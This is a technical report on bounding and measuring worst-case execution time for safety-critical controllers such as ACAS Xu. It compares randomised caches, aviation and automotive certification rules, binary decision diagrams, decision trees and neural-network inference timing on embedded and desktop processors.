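Randomised caches follow the second approach. In a conventional cache, the memory address determines where data can go. If several frequently used items are assigned to the same place, they repeatedly evict one another. Addresses can change whenever programmers rebuild the software, so a slow arrangement may never occur during tests and then occur in every run of the finished version. A cache with random placement draws a new arrangement for each run. Slow arrangements therefore have the same probability in tests and in operation, and a large enough sample will include them.

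Some slow arrangements are too rare to appear in a sample but common enough to matter, which weakens this argument. For example, a program might keep using the same five lines in a cache with 64 sets that hold four lines each. If all five land in the same set, they no longer fit and the program slows down sharply. The probability is (1/64)⁴, or about 1 in 17 million per run. A test of 10,000 runs would almost certainly miss this, but at one run a second it would happen about once in 4,700 hours. Supporters of the method answer that engineers can calculate how likely such arrangements are and deliberately cause them during tests. That requires an analysis of the program's memory accesses, so the method no longer relies on measurement alone.

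With random replacement, a cache chooses at random which line to evict. Any miss in the same set could have evicted a given line, so static analysis can guarantee far fewer hits than when the cache evicts the least recently used line. Designers therefore have to decide early whether to prove a bound or estimate a probability.

Most commercial processors do not have randomised caches. In a thesis, Rakesh Kumar randomised the order of the input images instead, and considered the platform suitable for MBPTA on that basis. Shuffling the images varies what is in the cache before each run, but the hardware still places and replaces data by fixed rules, so shuffling doesn't provide the probabilities on which the argument for randomised hardware depends.

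### What engineers use in practice

Measurement is about twice as common as static analysis. Akesson, Nasri and Nelissen (2020), in *An Empirical Survey-based Study into Industry Practice in Real-time Systems*, surveyed 120 practitioners in fields such as avionics, car manufacturing and consumer electronics. Of the 99 who answered the question about WCET methods, 67 percent used measurement-based tools and 34 percent used static ones, including 24 percent who used both. More than half of the respondents used measurement tools from their own organisation.

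The most common way to check deadlines was to run tests and look for overruns, which 61 percent did. Fewer than 10 percent used a commercial tool for schedulability analysis. Complex hardware may be one reason, since 81 percent of the systems contained a multicore processor.

The answers also show that many real-time systems tolerate some late results. Only 15 percent of respondents thought their system's most time-critical functions must never miss a deadline, while 45 percent thought these functions could miss some and 35 percent did not know. After a missed deadline, 45 percent of the systems report it and continue, and 30 percent restart completely. Avionics was stricter than the other large fields, with 79 percent of its respondents having hard deadlines, compared with 56 percent in the car industry and 27 percent in consumer electronics.

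Akesson and colleagues found their respondents mainly through their own and other academics' contacts, and more than 80 percent of respondents had some contact with real-time research. Static analysis comes largely from that research, so it may be less common in industry as a whole than among these respondents. The answers date from December 2019 to April 2020.

Researchers tend to be wrong about these habits. In a later 13-question quiz on the survey's results, 47 academics who had not seen them got 27 percent right on average, below the 33 percent expected from guessing. The 37 practitioners scored 35 percent.

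### What aviation standards require

Aviation authorities do not ask for trillions of test runs, because they do not treat software errors as random failures with a known rate. DO-178C, RTCA's standard for airborne software, assigns each program a level from A to E according to how serious its failure would be, with A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. A higher level requires more thorough development and checking, but the standard does not convert the level into a probability of failure.

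DO-178C covers worst-case timing in its section on reviews and analyses. According to Rapita Systems, the developer must account for how compiler options, linker options and hardware features affect the WCET. The final summary for the authority must state the timing margins, including the WCET. Under the standard, testing can also cover some of the items in the reviews and analyses section. A supporting document, DO-248, lists conditions that make the WCET harder to determine, such as caches, multiple interrupts and algorithms with many decisions.

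The standard leaves the choice of method to the developer. Rapita Systems reports, against its commercial interest, that certification authorities accept manual analysis combined with measurement. It also reports that many developers work this way. If the developer relies on a WCET calculated by a tool, the tool must itself be qualified, which means providing evidence that its results can be trusted for this purpose.

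The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more specific guidance for multicore processors in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), which applies when at least two cores are active and the hardware or any of the software is at level A, B or C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a counterpart, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). The European text describes one acceptable way to comply with the rules, and applicants may propose another if it is equally safe.

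EASA expects applicants to identify every interference channel, such as shared memory, shared caches and the connections between cores. The applicant then has to reduce the interference and verify that the chosen measures work. How the applicant determines the WCET depends on the result:

- If the platform has robust partitioning, no program can use more than its share of time, memory or other resources, whatever the other cores are doing. The applicant may then determine each program's WCET separately.
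- Without robust partitioning, the applicant may still do this for a program if the applicant shows that interference in its timing is under control.
- Otherwise, the WCET "should be determined by analysis and confirmed by test", with all the software running on the real processor in its final configuration.

In the last case, it is not enough to measure the program on an otherwise idle chip, or to calculate a static bound without confirming it by testing. EASA does not specify the type of analysis, the number of runs or the size of any margin. But it warns that simulations are less likely than tests on the real chip to reveal errors, because manufacturers keep many of the chip's internal mechanisms secret.

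If no software on the chip is above level C and the safety analysis does not require robust partitioning, the applicant may skip the interference analysis but must then test all the programs together. The guidance also suggests a "safety net" outside the processor, which detects failures and limits their effects.

Graphics processors and other coprocessors are exempt from the multicore objectives if another core controls them and they share no memory, cache or internal interconnect with the other cores. This exemption would not cover the accelerators in many embedded chips, because they share main memory with the processor cores.

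Research on neural networks does not always meet this standard of evidence. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) generate C code that spreads a network over several cores. Instead of studying interference in detail, they add a margin for it to every WCET. This is reasonable for comparing schedules, but an applicant would have to show that the margin covers the actual interference on the chosen chip.

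### Cars and industrial equipment

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, requires an upper estimate of the software's execution time but does not require static analysis. Rapita Systems describes WCET estimates as necessary evidence under both ISO 26262 and DO-178C. ISO 26262 also requires freedom from interference, including in timing, so developers have to consider whether one program could block another or take its processor time.

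ISO 26262 developed from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems that defines four safety integrity levels. For safety functions that operate continuously, the lowest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and the highest allows fewer than one per 100 million hours. The ten-million-run test's limit of about 1 in 1,000 per hour would be 100 times too high even for the lowest level.

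As in aviation, however, developers do not normally demonstrate these rates for software by counting failures. IEC 61508 recommends development and testing techniques for each level, including response-time tests and, especially at the higher levels, designs with a guaranteed maximum cycle or response time. A measured maximum can contribute to the tests but cannot provide the guarantee by itself.

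### New rules for machine learning in aviation

A trained neural network running on an aircraft's processor must meet the same timing requirements as any other software. The new European texts on machine learning add further requirements, such as those on training data and the behaviour of the trained model. A decision diagram that exactly reproduces a table would probably avoid most of these additional requirements, because no part of it is trained.

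EASA sorts artificial intelligence (AI) into levels by the role of the human user. At level 1 the system assists people, at level 2 it works with them and can act under their supervision, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. Its current guidance, *Concept Paper* Issue 02 (2024), covers machine learning at levels 1 and 2. A network that turned an unmanned aircraft away from danger without a supervising pilot would belong to level 3.

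EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to level 3 and to further techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

EASA (2026) summarised its approach to AI for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. The evidence it describes for an AI system covers requirements, verification, robustness tests, data quality and monitoring in service, but the summary includes no separate limit on execution time. The agency stresses that using AI must not lower safety expectations, so developers still have to provide the timing evidence that conventional software needs.

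EASA is also preparing binding rules and detailed specifications. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains specifications for trustworthy AI that EASA says respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply this general framework to individual fields of aviation. The September summary lists only the first proposal.

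The aviation industry is writing a standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, for the development and assurance of aircraft systems that contain machine learning. A joint committee of two standards organisations, EUROCAE and SAE International, has worked on it since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft between 1 August and mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

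ED-324 was still unpublished when Aït-Aïssa and colleagues wrote in March 2026, and it is unclear whether the committee met its June target. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information for the standard in June 2027, along with an analysis of what it lacks for reinforcement learning. Until authorities recognise ED-324, developers of airborne neural networks have to agree with the authority on the machine-learning evidence case by case, while DO-178C and the multicore guidance continue to govern timing.

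## How long a decision diagram or decision tree takes

A binary decision diagram (BDD) finds its answer by testing one input bit after another, so its execution time depends mainly on the number of tests, which cannot exceed the number of input bits. A decision tree works similarly, but its tests usually compare a number with a threshold, and the tree's depth limits how many tests it makes.

### Building and evaluating a diagram

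Boniol and colleagues illustrate BDDs with the function f = (x and y) or (y and z). It equals 1 if y is 1 and at least one of x and z is also 1. A full decision tree that tests x, then z, then y needs seven test nodes: one for x, two for z and four for y. Nagayama, in *Representations and Evaluations of Logic Functions using Multi-valued Decision Diagrams*, gives two rules for reducing such a graph:

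1. If two parts of the graph are identical, keep one and redirect the edges that led to the other.
2. If both edges of a node lead to the same place, remove the node, because its test makes no difference.

Three of the four y nodes are identical, leading to 0 if y is 0 and to 1 if y is 1, so the first rule merges them. The fourth, reached when x and z are both 0, leads to 0 either way, so the second rule removes it. Both edges of the z node reached when x is 1 now lead to the shared y node, so the second rule removes that z node too. Three nodes remain, one for each variable.

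The result is a reduced ordered BDD. It is ordered because every path tests the variables in the same order, and reduced because neither rule applies any more. For a given variable order, each function has exactly one such diagram, so software can check whether two functions are equal by comparing their diagrams.

The full tree for 30 input bits would have more than a billion nodes, so software avoids building it. Boniol and colleagues used CUDD, a library that combines small diagrams into larger ones and keeps a table of existing nodes so that it never creates a duplicate. They began with a small diagram for each state in the advisory table, true only for that state, and merged the diagrams of all states with the same advisory. They numbered the grid positions in Gray code, in which neighbouring values differ in one bit. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so this numbering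 lets them share more of the diagram.

To evaluate the diagram, a program starts at the root, reads the bit that the node specifies, follows the edge for 0 or 1, and repeats this until it reaches an end node. If x is 0, z is 1 and y is 1, the program makes three tests and returns 1. If x is 1, it skips z and makes two tests. Ebendt and Drechsler point out in *On the Sensitivity of BDDs with Respect to Path-Related Objective Functions* that no path tests a variable more than once. A diagram with n input bits therefore needs at most n tests, and an engineer can give n to a static analysis tool as the loop bound.

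The exact longest path is also easy to find. A program works upwards from the end nodes, taking the longer of the paths below each node and adding one. The result can be below n if no path tests every bit.

### Average and longest path length

The longest path length is the largest number of tests on any path. The average path length is the mean number of tests, with each path weighted by how often inputs follow it. If every test takes the same time, the longest path length determines the worst-case execution time and the average path length determines the mean execution time.

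Large diagrams have too many paths to list, but there is a shortcut. Each test is a visit to one node, so the average number of tests is the sum of the probabilities of visiting each node:

average path length = Σ P(path) × length(path) = Σ P(node visited).

In *Minimization of Average Path Length in BDDs by Variable Reordering*, Nagayama, Mishchenko and colleagues (2003) work through a diagram with six test nodes. According to Nagayama's thesis, the diagram's function is 1 if at least three of its four inputs are 1. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

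| Node | When the program visits it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First input | Always | 1.000 |
| Second input, first copy | First input was 0 | 0.500 |
| Second input, second copy | First input was 1 | 0.500 |
| Third input, first copy | One of the first two was 0 | 0.500 |
| Third input, second copy | Both of the first two were 1 | 0.250 |
| Fourth input | Exactly one of the first three was 0 | 0.375 |
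| Sum | | 3.125 |

The average path length is thus 3.125 tests, and the longest path has four. Listing the ten paths gives the same average, since one path has length 2 and probability 0.25, three have length 3 and probability 0.125 each, and six have length 4 and probability 0.0625 each.

The shortcut works for any distribution of inputs if the visit probabilities come from that distribution. For ACAS Xu, treating each bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1 would give the wrong mean. Only about 8 percent of the 2³⁰ possible bit patterns correspond to a state in the table, and those states do not occur equally often in real encounters.

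Two functions can have the same longest path but very different average path lengths. The AND of 30 bits is 1 only if all of them are 1, so a program can stop at the first 0. With random bits, it needs about two tests on average but 30 at most. Parity, which is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1, always needs all 30. In *Average path length of binary decision diagrams*, Butler, Sasao and Matsuura (2005) report that only parity functions have an average that reaches the maximum. They found that the average over all possible functions is close to the maximum, but much lower for benchmark functions. The average for a real circuit or controller therefore tends to be well below its worst case.

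### What the variable order changes

The order in which a diagram tests its variables can affect its size, its average path and its longest path. The table shows only three of the six orders for the function f above, because f treats x and z alike and swapping them changes neither the size of the diagram nor its longest path. The table gives the average path when each bit is equally often 0 and 1, and when x is 1 in 70 percent of inputs, y in 40 percent and z in 20 percent. With these unequal frequencies, swapping x and z does change the average, from 2.06 tests for the order x, z, y to 2.56 for z, x, y.

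| Order | Test nodes | Average, equal frequencies | Average, unequal frequencies | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, z, y | 3 | 2.25 | 2.06 | 3 |
| x, y, z | 4 | 2.25 | 2.12 | 3 |
| y, x, z | 3 | 1.75 | 1.52 | 3 |

Testing y first gives the shortest average path because a 0 determines the result immediately. The first and last orders produce diagrams of the same size, so a designer who looked only at size could choose the one that is slower on average. The longest path has the same length in all three.

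The differences can be much larger. Ebendt and Drechsler examine a function that is 1 if both bits are 1 in at least one of n pairs. With 15 pairs, a diagram that tests the two bits of each pair together has 30 nodes. If it tests the first bits of all the pairs before any of the second bits, it needs a separate path for every combination of first bits and grows to 65,534 nodes. The average path rises from 5.9 tests to about 17, while the longest path is 30 tests in both cases.

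For other functions, the order does change the longest path. In another of their examples, the inputs form n groups of n bits. The first group whose leading bit is 1 decides the result, which is 1 if all the bits in that group are 1. With five groups of five, a diagram that tests all the leading bits first needs at most 9 tests. A diagram that tests each leading bit last within its group may test the other four bits unnecessarily, and its longest path has 25 tests.

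Ebendt and Drechsler also searched for the best and worst variable orders for 23 benchmark circuits. For the median circuit, the worst order they found made the average path 2.1 times as long as the best order did, but the longest path only 1.1 times as long. The 75-input circuit *dalu* varied most. Its average path ranged from 4.9 to 26.4 tests and its longest path from 24 to at least 47. The search was heuristic, so the true ranges may be wider. On this evidence, a poor order usually lengthens the average path much more than the longest path.

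Even deciding whether a different variable order would make a given diagram smaller is NP-complete, so no known method finds the best order quickly in every case. Most tools use sifting, which moves one variable through all the positions by swapping it with its neighbours, keeps the best position, and then does the same for the next variable. Nagayama and colleagues adapted sifting to minimise the average path length instead of the number of nodes. A swap changes only the nodes for the two variables involved, so their program can update the average without going through the whole diagram again.

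Compared with orders chosen for small size, the method shortened the average path by up to 47 percent. The largest reduction was for *frg2*, a circuit with 143 inputs and 139 outputs. Its average fell from 4.4 to 2.3 tests per output, while its diagram grew by 15 percent. For *C880*, the average path fell by only 12 percent, and the diagram became ten times as large. Across 19 larger circuits, the average path fell by 15 percent and the number of nodes rose by 87 percent.

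These aims can conflict because a short average path needs early tests that settle the result, while a small diagram needs an order that lets many branches share the nodes below them. For one of the 19 circuits, though, both the average path length and the diagram size fell slightly. Fewer tests do not guarantee less time, because a diagram ten times as large is less likely to fit in the cache, and the extra misses could easily outweigh a 12 percent saving in tests.

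### Giving every path the same length

A designer can make every path the same length by applying only the first reduction rule. The result, called a quasi-reduced diagram, keeps the nodes whose tests make no difference, so every path tests every variable. This raises the mean number of tests to the worst case. For the AND of 30 bits, the program would always make 30 tests instead of about two on average.

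Multi-valued diagrams recover some of that time by testing several bits at once. A node that tests k bits has 2ᵏ outgoing edges, and the program selects one by the bits' value. A quasi-reduced diagram for n bits then needs n/k (rounded up) tests on every path. For the function that requires three of four inputs to be 1, grouping the bits in pairs gives a diagram with four nodes and exactly two tests on every path.

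Testing k bits at each node takes more memory, because each node stores 2ᵏ pointers. Nagayama measured memory use for 157 benchmark functions. For most of them, the number of nodes fell roughly in proportion to k, which partly offset the larger nodes. The table shows the average memory relative to a quasi-reduced diagram that tests one bit at a time, and the number of tests calculated for 30 bits.

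| Bits per test (k) | Tests for 30 bits | Relative memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.54 |

Testing two bits at once saves both time and memory. Three or four bits is the best choice if memory and path length matter equally, and four to six if path length matters more. But the memory figures understate the extra memory needed for regular timing, because even the one-bit diagram contains nodes that an ordinary reduced BDD would leave out.

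Nagayama also studied diagrams with groups of different sizes and with the second reduction rule applied. Their average path was half as long as that of ordinary BDDs, and they used no more memory, but their paths again differ in length.

When all paths have the same length, the execution time does not vary with the number of tests. On a processor with a cache, it can still vary because each node may or may not be in the cache.

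### Counting the tests for ACAS Xu

Boniol and colleagues encode the time until loss of vertical separation in 4 bits, the distance and the two angles in 6 bits each, and the two speeds in 4 bits each, for a total of 30 bits. There is a separate diagram for each previous advisory. Each diagram determines whether a given advisory is correct for a given state. Two more bits at the top of the diagram select the advisory to check, so a query needs at most 32 tests.

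The two selector bits can distinguish only four of the five advisories, so the diagram leaves out the one that would need the most nodes. Exactly one advisory is correct for any state, so if all four queries return "no", the answer is the omitted advisory. Finding the advisory therefore takes at most four queries, or 4 × 32 = 128 tests.

The number of queries varies with the input. A program that checks for "clear of conflict" first needs one query for most of the table, but three or four for some states that require a turn. Always making all four queries would remove this variation but increase the mean. Alternatively, a single diagram with five end nodes, one for each advisory, would need at most 30 tests in total. It might be larger, because two branches could share a part only if their results matched for all five advisories.

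The order of the bits does not affect the limit of 32, but it greatly affects the diagram's size. For the table whose previous advisory is a strong right turn, following the table's layout gave 902,180 nodes, and CUDD's automatic reordering reduced this to 483,638. The reordering moved the most significant bits of the distance, angles and speeds towards the top and the bits for the time until loss of vertical separation to the bottom. Boniol and colleagues conclude that this time has little influence on the advisory, and question the earlier decision to divide the neural networks by it.

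A pessimistic estimate of the time assumes that every test misses the cache. Suppose that fetching a node from main memory takes 100 nanoseconds, a typical figure for larger processors. The program cannot begin fetching the next node until the current one has arrived, so the delays add up:

32 tests × 100 ns = 3.2 µs per query

4 queries × 3.2 µs = 12.8 µs per advisory

Two memory refreshes of 350 nanoseconds each would add 0.7 microseconds. If three other cores made every access take four times as long, the total would be about 51 microseconds plus refreshes, or about one part in 20,000 of the one-second cycle.

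In practice most runs should be faster. All queries for one advisory pass through the same few top nodes, which will usually be cached after the first visit, and many paths end before testing all 30 bits.

The 100 nanoseconds is an assumption about the hardware, and the calculation leaves out interrupts and other tasks, so the estimate is not a WCET bound. The longest runs that Boniol and colleagues measured on ordinary processors took between 0.19 and 5.8 milliseconds. That is far more than cache misses in the diagram can plausibly explain, and interruptions are a more likely cause. On such a computer, isolating the program would probably reduce the worst case more than shortening the diagram's paths would.

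### Arranging a decision tree for the worst case

The nodes of a decision tree do not share branches, and different branches can test the inputs in different orders. A path may test the same input more than once, for example checking first whether a distance is below 20,000 feet and then whether it is below 8,000. The maximum number of tests is therefore the depth of the tree, which the designer can restrict during training.

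Programmers implement a tree either as a loop that reads nodes from an array or as nested if-else statements, which are faster in most cases. Hölscher and colleagues developed a way to reduce the WCET of an if-else tree without changing its decisions. In the machine code for each test, one branch continues with the next instruction and the other needs a jump, which takes longer. The programmer can choose which branch has the jump by inverting the condition and swapping the two blocks of code.

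A tree with 100 tests has 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, and analysing even one large tree takes a long time. The analysis tool needed up to 35 minutes per path and almost eight days in total for a randomly generated tree 18 levels deep with 4,880 paths. Hölscher and colleagues therefore estimate a path's execution time with their linear model. For trees up to 10 levels deep, the estimate is 235.5 cycles plus 27.4 for each level and 8.8 for each jump. On randomly generated trees with maximum depths from 4 to 18, the model explained 90 to 98 percent of the variation in the tool's results. It also ranked the paths in much the same order as the tool, which matters because only the slowest path determines the WCET.

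The algorithm starts at the leaves and works up. At each test, it compares the slowest paths in the two subtrees and gives the jump to the faster subtree. In a small example from the study, each level takes 2 units and each jump adds 1. The slowest path takes 2 units in the left subtree and 3 in the right. The whole tree takes max(2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 3) = 6 units if the right subtree has the jump, but max(2 + 1 + 2, 2 + 3) = 5 if the left subtree has it.

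This greedy method gives the best possible arrangement under the model. Let γ be the time a jump takes, and let the slowest paths of the two subtrees take times a and b, with a ≤ b. Excluding the test itself, the worst-case time is max(a + γ, b) if the faster subtree gets the jump and b + γ if the slower one does. The first is never greater, because neither a + γ nor b exceeds b + γ. Making a subtree faster also never makes the whole tree slower, so the algorithm can optimise each subtree separately, starting near the leaves, and still get the best arrangement for the whole tree.

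The possible gain from rearranging the jumps depends on the shape of the tree. Suppose a tree is a chain of ten tests, with a leaf branching off at each. If continuing along the chain always requires a jump, the longest path takes about 597 cycles in the fitted model. Moving the jumps to the leaves lowers this by 13 percent, to about 518 cycles. In a tree whose paths all have ten tests, rearranging the jumps cannot reduce the longest path's time, because some path always takes the jump at every test.

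Hölscher and colleagues trained trees on ten public datasets, with maximum depths between 1 and 50, and analysed the finished code with LLVMTA. They compared their method with plain code, in which the left branch always comes first, and with an earlier method by Kuan-Hsun Chen and colleagues that arranges the code to reduce the mean execution time. The table shows how much higher the WCET bounds of these two alternatives were than those of Hölscher's method for trees at least 20 levels deep.

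| Dataset | Plain code | Code tuned for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| satlog | 17% | 6% |
| letter | 15% | 2% |
| magic | 15% | 1% |
| sensorless-drive | 11% | 4% |
| wine-quality | 9% | 1% |
| adult | 8% | 1% |
| bank | 8% | 3% |
| covertype | 7% | 3% |
| mnist | 6% | 3% |
| spambase | 2% | 1% |

The study describes the largest difference as an improvement of up to 17 percent, which is a cut of about 15 percent in the plain code's bound. The advantage over the code tuned for the mean was only 1 to 4 percent for every dataset except satlog. In four cases, all with trees 6 or 11 levels deep, the code tuned for the mean had the lower bound. This can happen because the algorithm is optimal only for the model, which does not exactly match the tool's analysis.

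Tuning for the mean thus achieved most of the reduction in the WCET. Hölscher and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training tends to grow deeper subtrees where there are more examples, so the most frequently followed branch is often also the slowest. Avoiding cache misses also reduces both the mean and the worst-case time.

Tuning for the mean and tuning for the WCET conflict when the more common branch is the shorter one. Suppose 90 percent of inputs take a short branch and 10 percent a long one. Code tuned for the mean puts the jump on the long branch, which adds 8.8 cycles to the worst case. Code tuned for the WCET puts it on the short branch, which adds about 7 cycles to the mean. Collision avoidance could well have this shape, since most situations need no manoeuvre and a few tests may be enough to recognise many of them. Even then, the choice at each test affects only a few cycles, whereas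 reducing the depth by one level saves 27 cycles on the longest path, about three times as much as removing a jump.

The study compares only WCET bounds, so it does not show how much speed the WCET-tuned code loses on average. The bounds are for a strictly in-order processor and code compiled without optimisation. On a processor that predicts branches, a well-predicted jump takes much less time, so rearranging the code could save less.

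### Memory growth and discrete inputs

Adding an input bit to a BDD adds at most one test to its longest path but can double its size. Nagayama's formula for the largest possible quasi-reduced diagram gives 131,347 nodes for 20 bits and about 67 million for 30. Random functions of up to 20 bits came close to this maximum size. The largest ACAS Xu diagrams are far smaller than the maximum because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. A table without such regularity would hardly shrink.

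The size of a decision diagram depends heavily on the function, as arithmetic shows. In Nagayama's benchmarks, a diagram for adding two 8-bit numbers has 153 nodes, and one for 9-bit numbers has 180. For multiplication, the number of nodes rises from 10,112 at 8 bits to 28,332 at 9 and 82,077 at 10. If the count kept almost tripling with each bit, multiplying two 16-bit numbers would require tens of millions of nodes, but a query would still test at most 32 input bits plus the few that select the output.

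Boniol and colleagues estimate that a straightforward encoding of the scores in the ACAS Xu diagrams would need about 15 more bits and, for the same reason, make the diagrams substantially larger. Without the scores, the diagrams cannot combine the advice for several intruders.

Diagrams also need discrete inputs, so the program must first convert each sensor reading into a grid position. A binary search among 41 distances takes at most 6 comparisons, and the searches for all six ACAS Xu variables together take at most 30. The conversion adds little to the execution time, but any WCET bound for the complete evaluator must include it.

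Splitting a number into bits can make a diagram larger than a decision tree for the same controller, because one comparison in the tree may require testing several bits in the diagram. In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) instead build diagrams from the comparisons in a trained tree. On standard benchmarks, this closed an average of 88 percent of the size gap between bit-level diagrams and trees. A path then has at most as many tests as there are different comparisons, which may be more than the number of bits. For example, a variable with 41 values needs only 6 bits but has 40 possible thresholds.

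A finer grid represents the inputs more accurately but needs more memory. Girard (2012), in *Low-Complexity Quantized Switching Controllers using Approximate Bisimulation*, calculates how memory and time grow. Halving the grid spacing in each of n dimensions makes the table 2ⁿ times as large but adds only about n tests to the longest path through a tree that repeatedly halves the space. Halving the spacing for all six grid variables of ACAS Xu would make the table 64 times as large and raise the number of state bits from 30 to 36.

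In the worst case, Girard's tree grows as fast as the table, but it can be far smaller. One of his examples is a controller that switches a heater on and off to keep two rooms between 20 and 22 degrees. Its table has about a million entries, and the tree that replaces it has 27 nodes. Much of this reduction comes from states in which either setting is safe, so the designer can choose whichever makes the tree simpler. To allow for rounding to the grid, Girard designed the controller for a narrower range, from 20.25 to 21.75 degrees, and proved that the real temperatures then stay within the original limits.

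## How long a neural network takes on an ordinary processor

A plain feed-forward neural network runs all its layers and performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, whereas a path through a decision diagram can end early. The network's execution time therefore depends mainly on its size, the processor and the code that runs it. The arithmetic, the software and the memory can still make the time vary, and some newer models do more work for some inputs than for others.

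### Counting the work

A feed-forward network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every value from the previous layer by a stored weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. A neuron with inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1 computes 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 3 + 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

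A multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) is one multiplication and one addition. A layer with m inputs and n neurons needs m × n MACs. In code, the layer is a loop over the neurons with a loop over the inputs inside it, and both loop counts are constants.

Each of the 45 small ACAS Xu networks has 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and 5 outputs, one for each advisory. One evaluation needs

5 × 50 + 5 × (50 × 50) + 50 × 5 = 13,000 MACs.

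The network applies ReLU 300 times. Its 13,000 weights and 305 biases take 53,220 bytes at 4 bytes each, and all 45 networks together take about 2.4 megabytes.

### The shortest plausible time

Dividing the number of MACs by the maximum number a processor core can complete per cycle gives a lower limit on the execution time. The table shows this limit for a microcontroller, an embedded processor and a desktop core, using round numbers for clock speeds.

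| Core | MACs per cycle, at most | Cycles | Clock | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM Cortex-M4 | 1/3 | 39,000 | 100 MHz | 390 µs |
| ARM Cortex-A15 | 4 | 3,250 | 1 GHz | 3.3 µs |
| Desktop core | 16 | 813 | 4 GHz | 0.2 µs |

The Cortex-M4 needs at least one cycle each to read a weight, multiply and add. The Cortex-A15 and a typical desktop core have vector instructions, which apply the same operation to several numbers at once. A Cortex-A15 vector register holds four 32-bit numbers. The desktop core can start two vector instructions per cycle, each performing eight multiply-accumulate operations (MACs).

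Real programs take longer than these limits because they also run loops, apply activation functions and finish each layer before starting the next. The limits still show which designs are feasible. If ACAS Xu needs 300 evaluations in a one-second cycle, the microcontroller spends at least 117 milliseconds on them.

The limits also assume that the weights arrive as fast as the core can use them. *A predictable SIMD library for GEMM routines* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2024) describes a Cortex-A15 chip whose fastest data cache holds 32 kilobytes, which is less than one ACAS Xu network. That cache has 256 sets of two lines each and evicts the least recently used line. The weights fill 832 lines, so three or four lines map to each set, which has room for only two. If the program reads the weights in the same order every time, each line is evicted before it is needed again. Every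 evaluation is therefore slow but regular, because it has to fetch all the weights from the second-level cache, even straight after another evaluation of the same network.

If other programs have displaced the weights from all the caches, the core must read them from main memory. Fetching 832 lines one at a time, at 100 nanoseconds each, would take 83 microseconds. Most processors can do this faster, because the program reads the weights in a fixed order, so the hardware can fetch the next lines in advance. At 10 gigabytes a second, the transfer takes about 5 microseconds, which is still about 25 times the limit in the table for the desktop core. The state of the cache can therefore affect the execution time far more than the input does.

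Larger networks depend on memory speed even more. *CodeJeNN* (2026), which presents a tool that turns networks into C++ code, reports that memory access limits speed once the weights and layer outputs no longer fit in the cache. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers would shrink an ACAS Xu network to about 13 kilobytes but lose some accuracy.

### Arithmetic that depends on the data

A network performs the same operations for every input, but some operations take longer with certain numbers. Much of the research on this comes from computer security, because an attacker who measures the timing precisely can work out a network's secret weights or inputs.

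Activation functions are one cause of variation in running time. If the compiler translates ReLU into a branch, the processor has to predict whether each sum is negative. Each wrong prediction takes 10 to 20 cycles, so 300 of them would add 3,000 to 6,000 cycles, several times the desktop core's minimum for the whole network. An instruction that selects the larger of two numbers avoids the branch. *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) describes a neural-controller compiler whose generated code has no data-dependent branches except the ReLU comparisons.

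Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent are harder to run in constant time, because standard math libraries often use different methods for different input ranges. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) replaces them with approximations that execute the same instructions for every input. On a Cortex-M4, these always take 88 or 108 cycles, depending on the design, and run faster than the standard library functions. In *Leaky Nets* (2021), however, a constant-time ReLU took more cycles than the ordinary one for integers, although it was faster for floating-point numbers.

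Very small numbers can cause much larger delays. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, the smallest positive number with full precision is 2⁻¹²⁶. Nonzero numbers closer to zero, called subnormal, have a special representation, which many processors handle slowly. *BlackJack* (2023) gives 124 cycles for a multiplication with a subnormal result on one x86 system, compared with 10 for a normal result. *MammothDP* (2026) cites more than 200 cycles for multiplying subnormal numbers on an Intel Core i7, compared with 4 for normal numbers.

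If 1 percent of the 13,000 products in an ACAS Xu network were subnormal and each caused a separate delay of 114 cycles, the delays would add almost 15,000 cycles to the evaluation, about 18 times the desktop core's minimum. Tests with random inputs might never reveal this slowdown. Engineers can prevent it by switching the processor to a mode that treats subnormal numbers as zero, which changes the results negligibly.

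Programmers sometimes make execution time vary on purpose by skipping MACs that multiply a weight by zero. ReLU produces many zeros, and these products add nothing to the sum. If half the hidden neurons output zero, an ACAS Xu network needs only 6,625 MACs instead of 13,000. But for an input that leaves every neuron active, the program performs all 13,000 and also checks for zeros. Skipping therefore lowers the mean execution time but slightly raises the WCET. Removing weights that are themselves zero saves MACs on every input, because the designer knows those weights in advance.

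### Inference libraries

Most developers use general-purpose libraries for inference, the evaluation of a trained network. These libraries accept many kinds of network and set the memory layout of the data at run time, which makes them convenient but their execution less regular.

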